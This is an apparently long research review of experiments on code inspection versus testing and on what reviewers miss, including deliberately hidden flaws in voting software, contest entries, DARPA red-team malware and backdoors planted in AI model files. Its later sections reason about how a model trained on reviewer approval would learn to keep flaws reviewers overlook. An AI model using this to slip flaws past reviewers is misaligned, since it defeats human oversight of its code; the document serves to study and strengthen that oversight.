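Runeson and Andrews compared structural testing with a kind of inspection in which reviewers follow scenarios of how people will use the program. Their subjects were students at Washington State University, and the two C programs each had about 200 lines and nine faults. The original programmer had made all the faults by accident. Runeson and Andrews repeated the experiment in 2005 in the same course with the same materials. In 2008, Grönblom and Porres ran a modified version at Åbo Akademi University in Finland. Runeson, Stefik and Andrews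 analyzed all three experiments together in *Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments* (2014). The table gives averages per person, with inspection first and testing second.

| Experiment | People | Minutes spent | Faults detected, of nine | Faults located, of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State, 2003 | 30 | 105 / 115 | 2.43 / 3.27 | 2.20 / 2.63 |
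| Washington State, 2005 | 14 | 93 / 152 | 2.93 / 3.00 | 2.64 / 2.79 |
| Åbo Akademi, 2008 | 22 | 115 / 117 | 2.46 / 0.82 | 2.32 / 0.77 |

In Runeson and Andrews's 2003 experiment, testers detected significantly more faults than inspectors. Inspectors located the cause of a larger share of the faults they detected (91 percent versus 80 percent, calculated from the averages), which is why Runeson and Andrews describe inspection as better at isolating faults. Because testers had detected more faults, they also located slightly more in total, but this difference was not significant.

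In 2005, Runeson and colleagues tried to copy the first experiment exactly, but they didn't control how long people worked. The testers no longer had a lead. They spent about an hour longer than the inspectors and detected practically the same number of faults, so the inspectors detected more per hour.

The Finnish experiment reversed the original result. Inspectors detected three times as many faults as testers, and half of the testers detected none. Grönblom and Porres had changed several things, including the programs, the instructions for both methods and the source of the faults, which they seeded by hand. They also enforced a two-hour limit. Runeson and colleagues suspect that time was a factor but cannot say which change was responsible. They conclude that researchers are still far from being able to recommend either unit testing or inspection over the other.

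They also cite a survey of replications in software engineering. Researchers who repeated their own experiments confirmed the first result more than 80 percent of the time, but other researchers fully confirmed it in only 26 percent of cases. A single experiment on reading and testing, even one as careful as Basili and Selby's, therefore deserves little weight by itself.

In *What do we know about Defect Detection Methods?*, Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006) reviewed ten experiments and two case studies and found the results often inconclusive. They still recommended inspection for requirements and designs, and testing for code. Inspection is easy to accept for requirements, which can't be run, but the advice to test code rests on experiments that disagree, and the Finnish result came two years later. They also suggested that the methods might complement each other, since they find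 different types of defects.

### Fault types and combined methods

Basili and Selby sorted their 34 faults by type and compared the methods on each, using the results of all 74 people. An omission is a fault in which something is missing from the code. Omissions can belong to any of the other types, so the table's first row overlaps with the rest.

| Type of fault | Example | Which method found more |
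|---|---|---|
| Omission | No statement gives a variable its value | Reading and functional testing, ahead of structural testing |
| Initialization | A variable starts with the wrong value | Reading and functional testing, ahead of structural testing |
| Computation | The code adds where it should subtract | Reading, ahead of structural testing; functional testing not clearly different from either |
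| Control | An `if` has the wrong condition | Functional testing, ahead of both others |
| Interface | The code passes the wrong value to a procedure | Reading, ahead of both others |
| Data | The code miscalculates the position of an array's last item | No significant difference |
| Cosmetic | An error message has a spelling mistake | No significant difference, with only one such fault |

Structural testing did badly on omissions, as expected. When people used it on a program with omissions, 44 percent found none. Its weakness on control faults surprised Basili and Selby more, because structural testers choose their tests by following the paths through a program. But the discount function's `>` is a control fault too, and two tests that took both branches missed it. A functional tester's boundary tests are better suited to such faults.

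The readers' success with interface faults also makes sense, because a reader who combines descriptions of separate pieces of code has to check what each piece requires from the others.

These explanations fit the table well, but they came after the results, and some fault types had few examples. In their second experiment, Juristo and Vegas found no fault type on which reading did better than testing. The tendencies in the table are plausible but need more evidence.

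Differences like these are still the main argument for combining methods. If two methods each miss half of the faults, and they miss the same ones, using both is no better than using one. If their misses are unrelated, the pair misses a quarter, and if each catches everything the other misses, the pair misses nothing. Runeson and Andrews found that inspection and testing detected different faults, so some gain from combining them is likely.

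Part of that gain would come from adding any second person, because individuals vary so much that two readers will also find partly different faults. To show that mixing methods helps, an experiment has to compare a reader and a tester with two readers and with two testers. The differences by fault type suggest that the mixed pair would usually find the most faults.

### Tiny programs and seeded faults

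All of these programs were tiny by commercial standards. Basili and Selby considered theirs realistic for unit testing and did not claim that the results would hold elsewhere. Runeson and colleagues called programs of a few hundred lines "toy size" and accepted that critics may find them unrealistic.

The replications cannot settle this objection, because nobody repeated the experiment on a large system. In Basili and Selby's experiment, the professionals found the smallest share of the faults in the longest program, a 365-line database program. This is only a hint that size matters, because the program differed from the others in more than length.

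The replications show that the ranking of methods changes even among small programs, so no method is consistently best with an advantage that might grow or shrink with size. The high miss rates are much more consistent. Professionals and students missed about half of the faults or more, even though they had short programs, written specifications and a few hours to spend only on this task. Reviewers of a large system usually have less time per line, but they may know the system well, which the subjects did not, so they wouldn't necessarily do worse.

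Seeded faults can be harder to find than real ones, and Vallespir and colleagues think that inserting them makes an experiment less credible as a model of industrial practice. But seeding can't be the whole explanation for the disagreements between experiments, because the results also differed when the original programmers had made many or all of the faults. They had made many of the faults in Basili and Selby's experiment, where reading did best among the professionals, and all of the faults in the two Washington State experiments, where testing did best in 2003.

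The experiments also count only some of the defects that reviewers find in practice. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified over 750 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews. Three quarters of the defects made the code harder to understand or change but did not affect the software's visible behavior. An experiment that counts only wrong behavior therefore undervalues inspection for keeping code maintainable, although these extra findings don't lower the miss rate for faults that change behavior.

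Despite the complaint about size, Runeson and colleagues propose starting with even smaller and more artificial tasks, which are easy to repeat, and moving to realistic ones once a result holds up. In their own three experiments, uncontrolled differences such as working time were enough to hide any consistent effect of the method.

### Fixed faults and optimized authors

In all these experiments, the faults were in place before anyone began checking, and the code's author did not respond to the results. The experimenters also had good reasons to avoid certain faults. Juristo and colleagues used only faults that all three methods could detect when people applied them properly. Lott and Rombach note that an experiment is easier to interpret if every fault causes a visible failure and the faults interact as little as possible. An optimized author is not bound by these limits, and selection would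 favor faults that one of the methods cannot detect.

Selection does the most damage when everyone misses the same faults, but an average miss rate doesn't show whether they do. An ordinary experiment would find a miss rate of 50 percent if every reader had an even chance of catching each fault, and also if every reader caught the same half and missed the rest. A second reader would catch about half of the faults that the first one missed in the first case, and none of them in the second.

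Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they know how many people found each fault. Juristo and colleagues counted this and found that readers' success depended heavily on the program. This may mean that reading gives a program's author more room than testing does to select code that passes. But the experimenters chose seven faults for each program, while an author searching for one that readers overlook could try thousands.

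The share of faults found can also understate how often reviewers would reject a faulty program. Most of the programs had between six and 15 faults, and a reviewer who finds even one will normally send the program back. If a reviewer has an even chance of catching each of nine faults, and the chances are independent, the reviewer will miss all nine only once in 512 tries. But after training has removed the faults that a check catches easily, a program may have only one left, and the odds of catching it may be much worse than even.

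The subjects also had little reason not to report guesses. Runeson and colleagues discarded roughly as many false alarms as they counted real faults, and many of the false alarms were vague guesses for which the students faced no penalty. A reviewer at work who rejects correct code on a guess wastes a colleague's time, and so may approve a doubtful line that a student in an experiment would have reported.

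## Experiments on what human reviewers overlook

In the experiments that compared reading with testing, people knew they were looking for faults. Code review at work usually has a less specific goal. A developer proposes a change, often called a *pull request*, and a colleague reads the changed lines and comments on anything that seems worth fixing, from a bug to a confusing name. In several experiments that imitate this setting, researchers put a fault where any reader can see it and count how many people miss it.

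### Security flaws that reviewers were not looking for

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. They didn't mention security. Each person got one of two versions, and both had a vulnerability (a fault that an attacker can exploit) that came from not checking a user's input:

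- In the first version, the program pasted the user's text straight into a database command, so a user could type something that changed what the command did. This is *SQL injection*, a standard textbook attack.
- In the second, the program accepted a whole number without checking its range, and a negative number worked to the user's advantage.

Of the 80 people who got the first version, 65 percent found the vulnerability, compared with 21 percent of the 66 who got the second. The two flaws have the same cause and much the same fix, so the gap suggests that reviewers rely more on recognizing familiar patterns than on working out what an input could do. But there was only one example of each kind, so the two flaws may also have differed in other ways.

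Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection now found it, compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. The remaining 60 people, 41 percent of all participants, never found the flaw. Eight participants with the second version said they had noticed an ordinary bug elsewhere in the change and thought it was the vulnerability.

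No comparison group took a second look without a warning, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Less is More* by randomly assigning 150 people to different instructions before a single review. The participants reviewed a 160-line change that handled user registration and contained two vulnerabilities. If a database command failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break, and the code named MD5 near the top of the file.

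| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security issues, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security issues, with a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that people given one extra instruction about security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. Across both flaws, the share found rose from 12 to 54 percent, about four and a half times as much, which is still a very large effect.

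The security instructions helped reviewers pay attention but didn't give them knowledge they lacked. Among people who received the instructions without a checklist, those who missed the password in the log most often said they had overlooked the line, while those who missed the use of MD5 mostly said they didn't know enough. The one person who found the password without any security instructions worked at a bank that warns its staff about logging passwords.

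Developers may not realize how little they think about security. In the survey behind *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), most developers did not mention security when first describing how they review code. When the researchers asked about it, developers said they always consider it.

Telling reviewers to look for one kind of problem might make them miss others. The 2022 experiment can't settle this because the code change it used had no other faults to miss. Spadini and colleagues showed reviewers a comment that pointed out one bug and expected them to overlook bugs of other types. This did not happen, and when the comment was about a type of bug that developers rarely check for, it was a useful reminder to look for that type.

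Even people hired specifically to find security flaws miss many of them. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) paid 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including SQL injection. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Years of professional experience also did not predict success in either of Braz and colleagues' experiments. In the 2021 experiment, people did better if they reviewed code often or habitually thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own.

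Edmundson and colleagues also found that developers who reported more real vulnerabilities tended to report more false ones. Some reviewers may find more vulnerabilities only because they are quicker to call something a problem. This could also explain part of the effect of Braz and colleagues' instruction, because they measured whether people found the two vulnerabilities but not how often they objected to safe code. A team that wants reviewers to miss fewer vulnerabilities may have to accept more false alarms.

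All these flaws were ordinary faults, not planted ones. The participants in Braz and colleagues' experiments were volunteers, and most people who opened the study's web page never finished. Those who finished were probably more interested in code review than the average developer, but they had less at stake than someone reviewing their own company's software.

### Unguided reading, checklists and scenarios

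The 2022 results give little support for using checklists to counter inattention. Detection was about the same with and without a checklist, even when the researchers cut the list to seven items relevant to the change. Some participants ignored the checklist or read it only after they had finished reviewing. One participant with a checklist judged MD5 a good choice and approved it. Of the 76 people who received a checklist, 32 said it helped.

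The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from the checklist, because with about 40 people in each group, a gain of ten percentage points or more could be missed by chance. Everyone who had a checklist had also been told to look for security issues, so the comparison shows only what a checklist adds to that instruction. A checklist might help a reviewer who would otherwise not think about security.

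Earlier studies reviewed by Braz and colleagues had mixed results on whether checklists help reviewers. Oladele and Adedayo found that undergraduates with a checklist detected more issues and raised half as many false alarms as those who read without guidance. Rong and colleagues found that checklists helped guide students through a review. Akinola and Osofisan found no significant difference between reading with and without a checklist in another student experiment, and neither did Lanubile and Visaggio when people inspected requirements.

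In a study of software in use, Smarjov found that outside security researchers were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability if the developers had not followed a security checklist while writing the code. However, developers who fill out checklists may also be more careful in other ways. The result also concerns writing code rather than reviewing it, and a checklist that reminds an author to do something may not help a reviewer notice that it is missing.

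*Scenario-based reading* is a more demanding alternative that gives each reviewer a procedure for finding one class of fault. (The scenarios in Runeson and Andrews's experiments instead described how people would use the program.) Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared this method with checklists and unguided reading in an experiment where 48 graduate students inspected requirements documents in teams of three. Reviewers with scenarios found more faults than the others. They were better at finding the faults their scenarios targeted and no worse at finding the rest. Reviewers with checklists did no better than those without guidance.

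In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with professionals. They argue that checklists and unguided reading both leave reviewers to search unsystematically. A reader given a checklist item such as "Is sensitive data protected?" knows what matters but not how to check it. A scenario gives the reader steps that require examining even the parts of the document that look fine.

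Scenarios also divide the work, so three people following different procedures should miss fewer of the same faults than three who read the same way. This advantage disappears for any class of fault that no scenario covers. The original evidence is about requirements, not code, and some teams that repeated the experiment found no advantage for scenarios. Scenario-based reading is therefore promising, but it has much less support for code review than simply telling reviewers to look for a certain kind of problem.

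### The position of a file

Most review tools list the changed files in alphabetical order, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (*First Come First Served*, 2022) studied 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that files later in the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file contained tests.

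*Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that comments measure how active reviewers are, not how effective they are. The later files might have received fewer comments because they had fewer problems. Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 106 people reviewed a change of five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped the two files for about half of the participants.

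One of the bugs was almost the same as the fault in the discount function from the first section. According to the documentation, members at levels 2 to 4 got 10 percent off, but the code started the discount at level 3. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people (61 percent) found the bug. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36 percent) did. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64 percent lower odds of finding the bug when the file came last.

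The other bug was a missing `break` statement, which made the program continue into the next case and overcharge for shipping to the United Kingdom. Reviewers found this bug 52 percent of the time when its file came first and 43 percent when the file came last, a difference that was not statistically significant. Position may matter less for some bugs than for others, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect.

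Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention may fade over the course of a review, or that reviewers may use up their working memory on the earlier files. An earlier experiment by Baum and colleagues gives some support to the working memory explanation. People with more working memory were better at finding faults that involve several separate places in the code, but working memory was only weakly related to finding other faults.

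When asked afterward, about three quarters of the participants said that the file's position had not affected whether they found the bugs. Many may have been right, since moving the file changed the result for only about one person in four, but nobody can tell by introspection whether they were among those affected.

### Judging one's own search

In practice, reviewers don't know which faults the code contains, so they have to stop when the search feels complete. Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2024) tested a related judgment in *On (Mis)Perceptions of Testing Effectiveness*. Students used stepwise abstraction, functional testing and structural testing, each on a different small program, then said which method had found the most defects for them.

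In the first study, 11 of 23 students were wrong about which method had worked best for them. On average, the method they named had found 31 percentage points fewer of a program's faults than their best one. In the second, 19 of 37 were wrong, and the average gap was 25 points. Random guesses among three methods would be wrong about two thirds of the time. The students did somewhat better, but Vegas and colleagues could not rule out that the students' agreement with the true results was due to chance.

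These numbers probably overstate how badly people judge a method. Each student used each method on only one program, so a student's "best" method may have been the one they used on the easiest program. In the second study, the program significantly affected the results, but the method did not. As in the 2012 study by Juristo and colleagues, testers also got credit for failures they overlooked, so a student who reported what they had noticed could count as mistaken.

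In the second study, 11 of the 14 students who named reading as their most effective method were right, compared with only seven of the 23 who named one of the two kinds of testing. This fits Basili and Selby's finding that readers' estimates of their own success were more accurate than testers' estimates. Readers can at least remember the faults they found, while testers may not know which faults their tests exposed.

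Confidence also seems to depend on how easy the work feels. Most students in the second study liked functional testing best and found it easiest to apply. Twenty-two thought it was the method they had applied best, but only eight of them got their best result with it. If people stop when they feel they have worked carefully, an easy method or easy-to-read code may lead them to stop too soon. This is an extrapolation, because Vegas and colleagues did not study when people stop. If it is right, it is a reason to set the review time or the number of reviewers in advance.

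### Code that reviewers believe an AI wrote

Knowing that an AI wrote the code could make reviewers either more or less careful. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, expects reviewers to trust it too much. But in a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9 percent of developers said they initially trusted pull requests by AI less than those by people. The gap was only slightly smaller among developers who had reviewed more AI-written code. However, developers also say that they always consider security, so their answers may not describe how they actually review.

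Two experiments studied how reviewers behave when only the code's stated author changes. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they reviewed human-written code, some of which was labeled as the work of a language model. Reviewers spent longer on the code with that label but gave it the same scrutiny.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which each participant rated four pieces of code, three of them with seeded bugs. Labels described the code's author as a junior ("Level 1") or "Principal" developer and showed whether the author had used AI. The author's seniority biased the ratings, but the AI label did not. Reviewers may therefore rely more on their impression of the author's competence than on whether the author used AI, at least where using AI is normal.

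Reviewers can look at code longer or rate it lower and still miss the bug, so neither result shows how an AI label affects the miss rate. We can conclude only that the label seems to change reviewers' behavior less than their stated distrust would suggest. Any benefit from the label is probably small compared with the effect of telling people to look for security problems.

These experiments also can't show whether a language model's faults are harder to spot than a person's, because they held the code constant. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) covers 2,636 sessions in which students worked with code that AI had actually written, including the model's own bugs and small ones that the researchers added. However, the added bugs came with feedback, so the students' success in fixing them is weak evidence of whether they would have noticed them unaided.

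### Which weakness selection would reach first

None of these experiments used code selected to pass review, so we can only infer how reviewers would fare against an author optimized to pass it. Such an author would probably benefit first from the kinds of problems reviewers don't look for at all. In the 2022 experiment, 32 of 33 people without security instructions missed the password in the log. If training rewarded a model for such reviewers' approval, this flaw would almost never reduce its reward, whereas SQL injection, which 65 percent of reviewers caught in 2021, often would. Training would therefore tend to remove SQL injection, the more familiar flaw, and leave the logged password in place.

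Adding reviewers with the same instructions would barely help. If each reviewer has a 97 percent chance of missing a flaw, and their misses are independent, two reviewers will both miss it 94 percent of the time. If each has a 54 percent chance, as people did after being told to look for security issues, both will miss it 29 percent of the time. Real reviewers' misses are probably not independent, so the true figures would be higher, but changing what reviewers look for should still help more than adding another who looks for the same things.

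File order is probably a smaller problem. Its effect was clear for only one of two bugs, and a team can reduce it by giving each reviewer the files in a different order.

An author optimized against reviewers who are already looking for security problems would have to exploit gaps in their knowledge and reasoning instead of their inattention. The 2021 experiment suggests that knowledge and reasoning are a weak defense too, because a warning helped only 13 percent of those who had missed the unchecked number. Telling reviewers to look for security problems may therefore help less against such an author than it did in the 2022 experiment, where it worked because people could recognize many of the flaws once they paid attention. Training against attentive reviewers would remove those flaws first.

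## Experiments in which people hid flaws for reviewers to find

Someone who wants to get a flaw past a reviewer can imagine how the reviewer will read the code and replace any flaw that seems too easy to spot, doing by hand part of what training does automatically. David Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), uses the term "maliciously misleading code" for source code that is designed to look harmless but creates a vulnerability. Few researchers have asked people to write such code and counted how many of the flaws reviewers find. Two of the main attempts used voting software, where a dishonest insider would have an obvious motive.

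### Students who rigged a voting machine

In 2003, Dan Wallach's graduate security course at Rice University used Hack-a-Vote, a simplified electronic voting machine that Wallach and several students had written in about 2,000 lines of Java. For two weeks, students worked in pairs, playing dishonest developers who had taken money to rig an election without getting caught. They could change the vote count, let people vote more than once, expose how individuals voted or disable the machine. Each pair then had one week to audit the altered machines of two other pairs.

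Many of the flaws were meant to fool testers as well as readers. Some pairs guessed how an election official would test the machine and made it behave properly under those conditions.

Two pairs audited each machine. All but one of the flaws were found by at least one pair, and about two-thirds were found by both. The auditors sometimes noticed the suspicious code but did not work out what it would do to an election.

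These figures imply that each pair missed roughly one flaw in five. If the misses were independent, both pairs would find 64 percent of the flaws, only one pair would find 32 percent, and both would miss 4 percent. The actual results were close to this, so a second audit probably helped a great deal, but the class was too small to support further conclusions.

The auditors had several advantages over people who certify real voting machines:

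- They knew the original program, having spent two weeks altering it themselves.
- The code was short, clean and well commented. A commercial voting machine of the time had over 50,000 lines.
- The rules did not allow the pairs to rewrite major parts of the program.
- They knew that somebody had tried to hide something.

The reviewers also had handicaps. They were students with other classes, and they had to divide one week between two machines. The honor code prohibited them from comparing the altered program with the original, which would have shown them every changed line. However, a real auditor usually has no clean original to compare against.

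Wallach kept using the exercise. In *Hack-a-vote*, a news report on a later class, Wallach says students "often, but not always" find the flaws, and doubts that certification of real voting machines would do as well.

### Three flaws in a hundred lines

Ka-Ping Yee designed Pvote, a voting program of fewer than 500 lines, to be easy to verify. In 2007, security experts reviewed it. For part of the review, Yee gave them a version with three flaws added, one easy to find, one of medium difficulty and one hard.

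David Wagner, who ran the study with Yee, later described the conditions in a message that appears in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013). The reviewers knew which 100 lines to search. They had a detailed document explaining why the original program should be secure, and they could question the program's authors. Yee warned them to treat the authors as adversaries who might lie, but promised true answers to any factual question the reviewers could in principle check themselves, such as how the programming language works. This saved time without requiring the reviewers to trust anyone's opinion of the code.

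The experts spent a combined total of about 20 hours searching, or 12 minutes per line. All of them found the easy flaw, one found the medium flaw, and nobody found the hard one. The average reviewer therefore missed at least half of the flaws, even though conditions were far better than in an ordinary code review.

Every reviewer found something wrong with the program, so all of them would still have rejected it. But a real attacker would have no reason to include the easy flaw, and the program would have passed if Yee had planted only the hard one.

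The reviewers also commented on fatigue and on trust in the author. Both limit how much further reading can help. A reviewer who is tired after several hours gets less from the next one, and a reviewer who accepts the author's explanation of a difficult passage is trusting the person they are supposed to check. Yee argued for combining reading with testing and static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it.

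The argument makes sense, since a flaw would then have to get past all three, but the tests must be hard to predict. Wagner says the bug deliberately inserted in the posted version would survive the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals. Adding that test to the review would therefore not have exposed the bug.

### Reviewers who had no warning

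Unlike the auditors of both voting programs, the people tested in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) did not know at first that they were looking for a planted flaw. The researchers added hidden code to files that define two AI models, so that a secret trigger in the input would change a model's behavior. The additions made up 1 to 1.5 percent of each file and matched the style of the surrounding code.

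Fourteen machine learning practitioners, ten of them PhD students, had 15 minutes to compare a clean and an altered version of each file and say which they preferred. Nobody raised a security concern. They preferred the altered version in 18 of the 28 choices, for reasons such as coding style and apparent extra features.

Briglia and colleagues then told the participants that the files might contain a backdoor, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One person found one of the two backdoors, and nobody found the other. Several people flagged harmless code instead.

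In the experiment by Braz and colleagues on logged passwords and weak encryption, telling reviewers to look for security problems raised the share of flaws found from 12 to 54 percent. The warning in Briglia and colleagues' experiment had almost no effect. One explanation is that Braz and colleagues used ordinary flaws that many developers could recognize once they paid attention, while Briglia and colleagues designed theirs to look like a normal part of the model. But Briglia and colleagues' reviewers had only five minutes for four files, and more time might have helped considerably.

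The participants also had a clean version of each file, which the Hack-a-Vote rules prohibited. A standard file-comparison tool would have shown them the altered lines, although they would still have had to recognize that those lines were malicious. Briglia and colleagues do not say whether anyone used such a tool. They followed the procedure of an earlier study by Langford and colleagues, and they present their results as qualitative evidence because so few people took part.

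### Contest programs that mislead readers

Programmers also write misleading code for fun. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) lists a series of contests, starting with the Obfuscated V Contest that Daniel Horn organized in 2004. Entrants wrote programs that appeared to count votes correctly but miscounted them, in some cases only on Election Day. That contest inspired the Underhanded C Contest, which ran in most years from 2005 to 2015. Later contests covered cryptography, JavaScript and Solidity, a language for contracts that run on blockchains.

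The judges of the 2004 contest favored programs that looked correct, so the entrants were optimizing against a human reader. But the judges knew that every program was malicious, and nobody mixed the entries with honest programs and gave them to unsuspecting reviewers. The contest therefore doesn't measure how often human reviewers miss hidden flaws.

Such code can be hard to understand even for someone who knows it is malicious. Wheeler looked for the exact lines responsible and found that the organizers' explanations of four entries were wrong or misleading, or described an attack that was missing from the published code. Wheeler also found the flaws hard to spot at first but easier with practice, and suggests training reviewers on examples. The benefit of practice is one person's impression, and Wheeler went through the entries from hardest to easiest, which could also explain why the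 flaws became easier to spot.

Wheeler then asked how many of the programs some simple precautions would catch. One entry had no working attack, which left 40 programs in C and C++. Twenty-five of them relied on one of five familiar kinds of trick, and several of these kinds are also common accidental mistakes. Wheeler chose five countermeasures:

- Run the program with a tool that detects improper use of memory.
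- Sharply limit macros, a feature of C that replaces parts of the program's text before the compiler processes it.
- Ban names that a reader could mistake for numbers.
- Use an editor that colors different parts of the code, and automatically reformat the code so that comments stand apart from it.
- Compile the program with many of the compiler's warnings switched on.

Of the 40 programs, 30 were caught by at least one of these. A compiler warning should have caught one more but didn't, apparently because of a bug in the compiler. Wheeler judged that another six would look suspicious to a human reader, for instance because they were strangely repetitive. The remaining three were neither detectable nor suspicious, though Wheeler thought more warnings or closer review of unusual code could deal with them too.

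Results would probably be worse in practice. Wheeler chose the countermeasures after studying the programs, and acknowledges that some may find this unfair, but says the aim was only to show that a few simple measures can often work. Wheeler predicted what the memory tool would find without running it on every program. The judgment about suspicious code came from someone who already knew that the programs were malicious. The published entries may also have been easier than they could have been, because Wheeler had entered the contest several times and the judges kept only the first and easiest of those entries in each category.

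The analysis also gives no false alarm rate. A set of warnings that caught 75 percent of malicious programs would be of little use if it also flagged most non-malicious ones.

A larger problem is that the contestants were trying to fool readers, not compilers. The countermeasures probably did well partly because nobody had selected the programs to pass them, as with method B in the first section's invented example. If the contestants could have run the five countermeasures before submitting, they could have discarded the 30 programs that failed and entered only the ten that passed, and the countermeasures would have caught none of them.

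Wheeler recommends publishing some countermeasures and keeping the details of others private, so that attackers can't be sure of avoiding them all. The private ones would work like held-out tests, as long as attackers did not learn about them by seeing which of their programs got rejected.

Some automatic tools now look specifically for planted code. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) reports that one such tool, Lily, detected an average of 90 percent of backdoors when it checked individual changes to a program and 83 percent when it checked whole releases. Its false alarm rates were 0.2 percent for changes and 4.3 percent for releases, so a project with 10,000 honest changes would get about 20 false alarms. Lily also withstood the evasion strategies that its developers tried, but an attacker might find others.

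### Authors who had the checker's source code

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the most demanding experiments. To develop better ways to find malicious Android apps, it hired "Red Teams" to write apps with hidden malicious behavior and research groups to detect it.

Ernst, Just and colleagues (2014) evaluate their white-box checker in *Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store*. Someone first lists which kinds of data the app may send where, such as location to a map service. Programmers then add labels to the code, and the checker proves that no other flow of data can occur, apart from exceptions that a person must approve. For example, a game might legitimately read the player's photos and send high scores over the internet, but the checker would flag the game if the photos could also reach the internet.

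The Red Teams had 20 members, employed by five companies, and most were full-time security analysts. They had the checker's source code, its documentation and its developers' analysis of its weaknesses. They delivered 72 apps in five batches over eight months. After each of the first three batches, they received the results and used them to make later malware harder to find. The term "optimized authors" fits them almost fully, although they had only three rounds of feedback.

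Of the 72 apps, 57 were malicious, and 47 of those misused data in a way the checker was supposed to cover. Ernst and colleagues report detecting 96 percent of these 47, or 45 apps. They also report detecting 82 percent of all the malware, but 45 out of 57 is 79 percent, so one of the figures is probably slightly off.

The checker failed on malicious behavior that it could not express. Two apps were allowed to send data off the phone only if they encrypted it first, a condition the checker could not state. Ten other malicious apps did harm without misusing data. One of these, a backup app, swapped digits in phone numbers, which even a sound proof about data flow would not rule out.

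The Red Teams also adapted to the check. Some of their early apps used the phone's location, the time of day or random numbers to trigger malicious behavior. The Red Teams stopped doing this because the checker's warnings made it easy to notice. Ernst and colleagues added features to the checker in response to what the Red Teams wrote, and they warn that it may have become tuned to these particular opponents.

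DARPA also hired a control team of four PhD students to examine two of the batches with existing tools. The students had about the same experience as the researchers.

| Batch | Researchers: correct verdicts | Researchers: time per app | Control team: correct verdicts | Control team: time per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 80% | 42 minutes | 60% | 9.5 hours |
| Fifth | 75% | 1.25 hours | 63% | 2.3 hours |

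The researchers were more accurate and much faster. A correct verdict could be either a detected attack or an approved honest app, so these percentages don't give a miss rate. Since 79 percent of all the apps were malicious, someone who called every app malicious would have been right 79 percent of the time.

The researchers' score fell by five points between the third batch and the fifth, after the Red Teams had received more feedback. The batches averaged only 14 apps, so a five-point drop amounts to less than one app and is too small to show that the researchers' performance got worse.

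Another group in the same program relied more on human judgment. *Security Toolbox for Detecting Novel and Sophisticated Android Malware* (Holland, Deering and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that gives analysts a map of an app's parts and the connections between them. An analyst forms a suspicion, asks the tool to show the relevant connections, and refines the question until they can confirm the suspicion or rule it out.

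The team audited 77 apps, 62 of them malicious, and judged 66 correctly. Of the other 11, it missed the malware in five, or 8 percent of the malicious apps, and in six it found malicious behavior that the Red Team had not intended. If the team also overlooked planted malware in all six, the miss rate would be 18 percent. Both rates are much lower than those in most experiments on ordinary faults, and the team consistently did better than the control team.

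Neither comparison separates the effect of the tools from the effect of the people. *Sound and Precise Malware Analysis for Android via Pushdown Reachability* (2013) reports an experiment in which the same people used both tools. Five students judged 52 DARPA apps, first with an analyzer based on a common method and then with a more precise one, and no student judged the same app twice. They were significantly faster and more accurate with the more precise analyzer. Practice may have contributed, but the result suggests that better white-box analysis helps people find deliberately hidden flaws.

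### Small programs and restricted languages

Developers can also make a program easier to check by how they write it. Election officials prepared Pvote's screen images in advance, so the voting machine only had to display them and record the voter's choices. This helped keep the program short, which left fewer places to hide a flaw. Yee also wrote it in a limited subset of Python, with fewer features whose effects might surprise a reader.

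Wheeler applies the same idea to existing languages with limits on macros and names. The developers of Solidity used the entries in their contest to improve the language and its compiler, which now warns about some of the constructs that contestants exploited.

These measures do not replace the other checks. Experts did not find Pvote's hard flaw in 20 hours of reviewing 100 lines of code in a restricted language. Java prevents many of the memory errors that contestants exploited in C, but the Hack-a-Vote students used Java's own features to mislead readers. Many winners of the cryptography contest hid their flaws in the mathematics instead of the code. Wheeler concludes that specialists have to review such programs in depth, though simpler countermeasures could leave them more time for it.

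Restrictions also annoy honest programmers. Wheeler cites Les Hatton's analysis of MISRA C, a set of rules for using C in critical systems. Hatton applied the 2004 version to real code and found far too many false alarms for each real problem. Defenders say the rules are meant to keep programmers away from dangerous constructs, not to find bugs. That argument is stronger when the author is optimized to pass the check, because an outright ban on a construct leaves no room for a convincing excuse.

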